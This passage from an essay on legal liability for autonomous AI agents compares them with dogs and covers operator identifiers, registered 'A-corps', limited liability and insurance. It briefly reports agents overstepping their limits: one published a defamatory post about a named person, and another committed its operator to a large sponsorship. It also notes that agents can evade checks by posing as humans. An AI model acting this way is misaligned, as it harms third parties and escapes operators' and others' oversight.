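German courts have left open when responsibility for a released animal ends, but a clearer rule is possible for an AI agent. The operator's responsibility for new harm could end once they have stopped the program, cancelled its scheduled tasks and withdrawn its passwords. Giving up a dog means finding it another home, but these steps take only a few minutes, so the law has little reason to release an operator who skips any of them.

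Many abandoned agents will stop when a payment card expires. One that runs a downloaded model on a home computer can continue until somebody unplugs it. By then the operator may have closed the email account, and the host may have deleted its logs. Someone would still be responsible under the rule on abandoned animals, but the victim would have no way to find that person.

### Tags, chips and agent identifiers

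The German state of Bremen has one of the most complete systems for linking dogs to their keepers. Under the *Bremisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden (BremHundeG)* (2025), a keeper must have the dog fitted with a microchip with a unique, unchangeable number, enter that number in a recognised pet register, and buy liability insurance. A keeper who breaches any of these duties can be fined up to €5,000. Since July 2026, most new keepers have also had to pass a theory test before getting a dog and a practical test within the first year.

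A microchip works for a dog because it stays in one body, and whoever catches the dog can scan the chip and look up its number in a register. An agent has no body, and its operator can delete a number from a text file or copy it into fifty other agents. Software therefore needs a different kind of mark, such as a *digital signature*, which is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to each message. Anyone can check the code against a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

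| For dogs | Equivalent for agents | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, which puts the owner on an official list | Registration of the operator before the agent starts | Hosts, developers or platforms that refuse unregistered operators |
| Tag on the collar | A label on the account naming the operator or giving a number | A check that the label is genuine, since anyone can type a false name |
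| Microchip and register | A secret key that signs each action, and a register of public keys | Proof of identity at registration, a way to cancel stolen keys, and platforms that reject unsigned actions |

A licence achieves little if nobody checks it. Great Britain abolished its dog licence in the late 1980s, when it cost 37 pence and only about half of owners had one. Unlicensed agents would be harder to spot than unlicensed dogs, because neighbours can't see what runs on a home computer.

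A check on who owns an agent would most likely happen when the agent tries to enter a website. Jordi Weinstock suggested to the Harvard Gazette that a bank's site could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner. A shop might let agents browse but not buy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024), which Arbel and colleagues cite, proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single conversation, with information that others can look up.

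Such a system does not have to publish anyone's name. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a credit card: a shop can verify the card, but only the bank knows who holds it unless a court orders disclosure. If MJ Rathbun's account had carried an identifier like this, Shambaugh could have made one request to the register instead of tracing the operator through four or five companies. He would still have had to persuade a judge that he had a real claim.

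But an agent can avoid the check by posing as a human. Arbel and colleagues would not require people to identify themselves when they act on their own behalf, so an operator could just not mention the software. A platform could look for signs such as 59 hours of unbroken activity, but the agent may have done harm by then. The platform could also make every user prove that they are human, but that might end anonymous speech for people who need it, such as employees reporting a crime. Identifiers are therefore easier to justify for payments and changes to other people's accounts, where users often already have to identify themselves, than for blog posts.

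### A registered company for each agent

Arbel and colleagues go further than identifiers and want agents to act through a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list its owners and public keys.

When someone creates an A-corp, an AI system receives the main secret key and can issue limited permissions to others. One sub-agent might be able to view network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The register could publish these limits, so that a transaction above the limit would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the card's limit. Heyneman's agent could not have committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs if the organisers had checked a register that showed a limit of 500 francs.

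The proposal is meant to provide two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects each act of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can influence the systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because a human often cannot predict or watch what an agent does. They ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish Wal-Mart but not the employee.

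Nobody would have to work out which copies and sub-agents belong together. The A-corp holds the money and computing power an agent needs to achieve anything, so the system with the main key has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Suppose one copy of Claude must book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the first gives the second full control of the money, it may end up with a ticket to Copenhagen, so it should grant only narrow permissions. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems will run out of money and disappear. Those that remain should behave like single agents and avoid wrongs that would cost them their assets.

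This mechanism rests on economic theory and a comparison with human firms, and it suits a trading business better than a hobby. MJ Rathbun earned and owned nothing. If its operator had put $50 into an A-corp, the threat of losing that money would have been a weak reason to leave Shambaugh alone, especially if the operator could add more the next day. Thin identity would have helped Shambaugh far more.

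It would also have to be compulsory. Arbel and colleagues accept that the market will not protect strangers, who do not choose which agent harms them, just as a pedestrian does not choose which vehicle hits them. Because some agents will lie about who they are and some businesses will prefer not to ask, Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take significant actions to present credentials, and businesses and platforms to check them. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Neither incident would clearly be covered by that version.

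### Would limited liability shelter operators?

Shareholders in an ordinary company can lose their investment but do not normally have to pay the company's debts. Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps the same protection, which seems to help people run risky agents cheaply.

Suppose a hobbyist puts $300 into an A-corp, and its agent does $20,000 of damage to a stranger's server. If the hobbyist was careless, they are still personally liable, because a company does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. If the hobbyist was careful, they would have owed nothing under negligence law, so the stranger gains $300 from the A-corp. But under a strict liability rule like the German one for pets, even a careful hobbyist would have owed the full $20,000, and limited liability would reduce what the stranger can recover to $300. The objection therefore applies mainly to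 strict liability.

Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. But as Lior argues, liability can also affect how many agents people run. The injured person also needs the money whether or not liability deterred anyone.

They also rely on *veil piercing*, which lets a court make a company's owners pay when, for example, the company is a cover for fraud or has too little money for what it does. The second ground may not succeed on its own. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite, a pedestrian injured by a taxi alleged that Carlton had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make Carlton pay personally. The judges said that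 if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

Legislators could require each A-corp, from the start, to hold a minimum sum or an insurance policy. Without that requirement, victims who searched the register would often find a company with no money to pay them. Arbel and colleagues say they are not dogmatic about limited liability and would consider abolishing it if it worked badly in practice.

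### Why people bitten by dogs often get paid

Most dog owners could not pay for a serious injury from their savings, but they seldom have to, because their home insurance pays. *Dog-Related Injury Claims on the Rise in 2025* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports that American insurers paid $1.86 billion on 28,450 dog-related injury claims in 2025, an average of $65,450 per claim. Standard policies for homeowners and tenants usually cover $100,000 to $300,000, and the owner pays anything above that.

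Nibbelin also reports about 90 million pet dogs and more than 4.5 million bites a year, so fewer than one bite in a hundred leads to an insurance claim, presumably because most are minor or happen within the family. The payments average about $21 a year across all the dogs. Insurance can compensate the bitten person even when the owner couldn't afford to.

Some governments require dog owners to carry liability insurance. The pet insurer Agila's survey of the German rules, *Übersicht zur Hundehaftpflichtversicherung in Deutschland* (2026), lists seven states that require it for every dog: Berlin, Bremen, Hamburg, Lower Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia. Eight others require it, or can require it, only for certain dogs, such as particular breeds or dogs that have bitten someone. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern has no such rule.

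The minimum cover is commonly €500,000 for injury and €250,000 for property damage, as in Bremen. Saxony-Anhalt also requires €500,000 for other financial loss. A law on AI agents would need a similar requirement for financial loss, because agents rarely injure anyone.

### Does a home policy cover an agent?

The liability part of a standard American home policy covers "bodily injury" or "property damage" caused by an "occurrence", which essentially means an accident. PropertyCasualty360's *HO 00 14 Homeowners 14* (2021) reproduces the wording. If an agent switched on a stove and started a fire that spread next door, the operator would have a good claim on the policy. Harm to Shambaugh's reputation or the gym member's booking is neither bodily injury nor property damage, so the basic policy would not cover it.

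An *umbrella policy*, which people buy on top of home and car insurance, covers more. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard form covers libel and slander, which the home form covers only if the owner buys an addition. The insurer must also defend the policyholder against a covered claim, even a groundless one. None of the form's 23 numbered exclusions mentions AI, although individual insurers can add exclusions.

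Such a policy might have covered MJ Rathbun's operator. The policy excludes business activities, but the operator described an unpaid experiment. It also excludes libel that the policyholder published or ordered knowing it was false, but the operator denied having read the post. As with the rule on actual malice, an operator who never looks is better off than one who reads a false post and allows its publication. But the operator would have had to identify themselves to the insurer, and Shambaugh could hardly claim on the policy of someone he could not name. The gym member would get nothing even from this broader policy, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

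Business insurers are already withdrawing cover for AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions published by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, whenever the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns a company's products and completed work.

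The definition of generative AI is wide enough to include any system that learns from data and can produce text, images or code. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the American insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes a warning that the language could exclude "any loss where AI played a role". Some insurers have gone further with "absolute" exclusions. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* says these extend to statements by chatbots or virtual agents, and to a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

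It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have approval to exclude AI damage from corporate cover. It also cites estimates that a large majority of new commercial policies use the standard wording. But Joe Lam, who helped write that wording, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a customer at all.

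All three standard exclusions are for commercial policies, so a hobbyist's home policy may still cover an AI accident because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers may later exclude AI from home policies too, as they have excluded dogs. Claims Journal's *Industry Developing Dog Exclusions for Homeowners Policies* (2011) describes an exclusion for a particular dog, with advice to identify the animal by more than its name. The owner could change the dog's name to evade the exclusion, and an exclusion for a particular agent would be even easier to evade.

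### Should hobbyists have to buy insurance?

Compulsory insurance would help victims who win a judgment under the other rules but cannot collect it. It would also make strict liability less harsh, because a careful operator whose agent caused an expensive accident would pay premiums rather than the full damages. An insurer could charge more for ten agents than for one, and offer a discount to operators who require approval for payments or keep secure logs. In Germany, a compulsory insurer, unlike a voluntary one, usually has to pay the victim even if the policyholder has broken the terms of the policy, for example by not paying the premium.

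The practical objections to requiring insurance are serious. Insurers can use decades of claims to price policies for dogs, but they have almost no claims data for hobbyists' agents. A faulty update to a popular model could also make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day, leaving an insurer with all its claims at once, whereas dogs bite independently. For most hobbyists, the paperwork might cost more than the risk. If one agent in ten thousand did $20,000 of harm each year, a fair premium would be $2 a year before expenses. Teenagers and volunteers might give up useful projects, and the operators most likely to cause trouble would be the least likely to buy a policy.

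Those objections are much weaker against a duty to insure only powerful agents, similar to the German states' rules for dangerous dogs. An agent would need insurance if it could spend large sums, change records on other people's systems or publish about named people without approval, but not if it only sorted its operator's own email. Platforms could ask for proof of insurance before granting a powerful agent access, which would be easier than inspecting home computers. The policy would have to cover defamation and financial loss, since it would not have helped Shambaugh or the gym member otherwise. Insurance should not be compulsory until insurers are willing to sell it at a reasonable price, or the duty would amount to a ban.

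Even then, some operators would remain uninsured or unknown. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for agents could collect a small charge on paid use of models. People who run free models at home would contribute nothing, so paying users would cover the harm those people caused. The fund would also need a minimum claim, since investigating a small loss, such as a missed place in a pilates class, would cost more than the loss itself.
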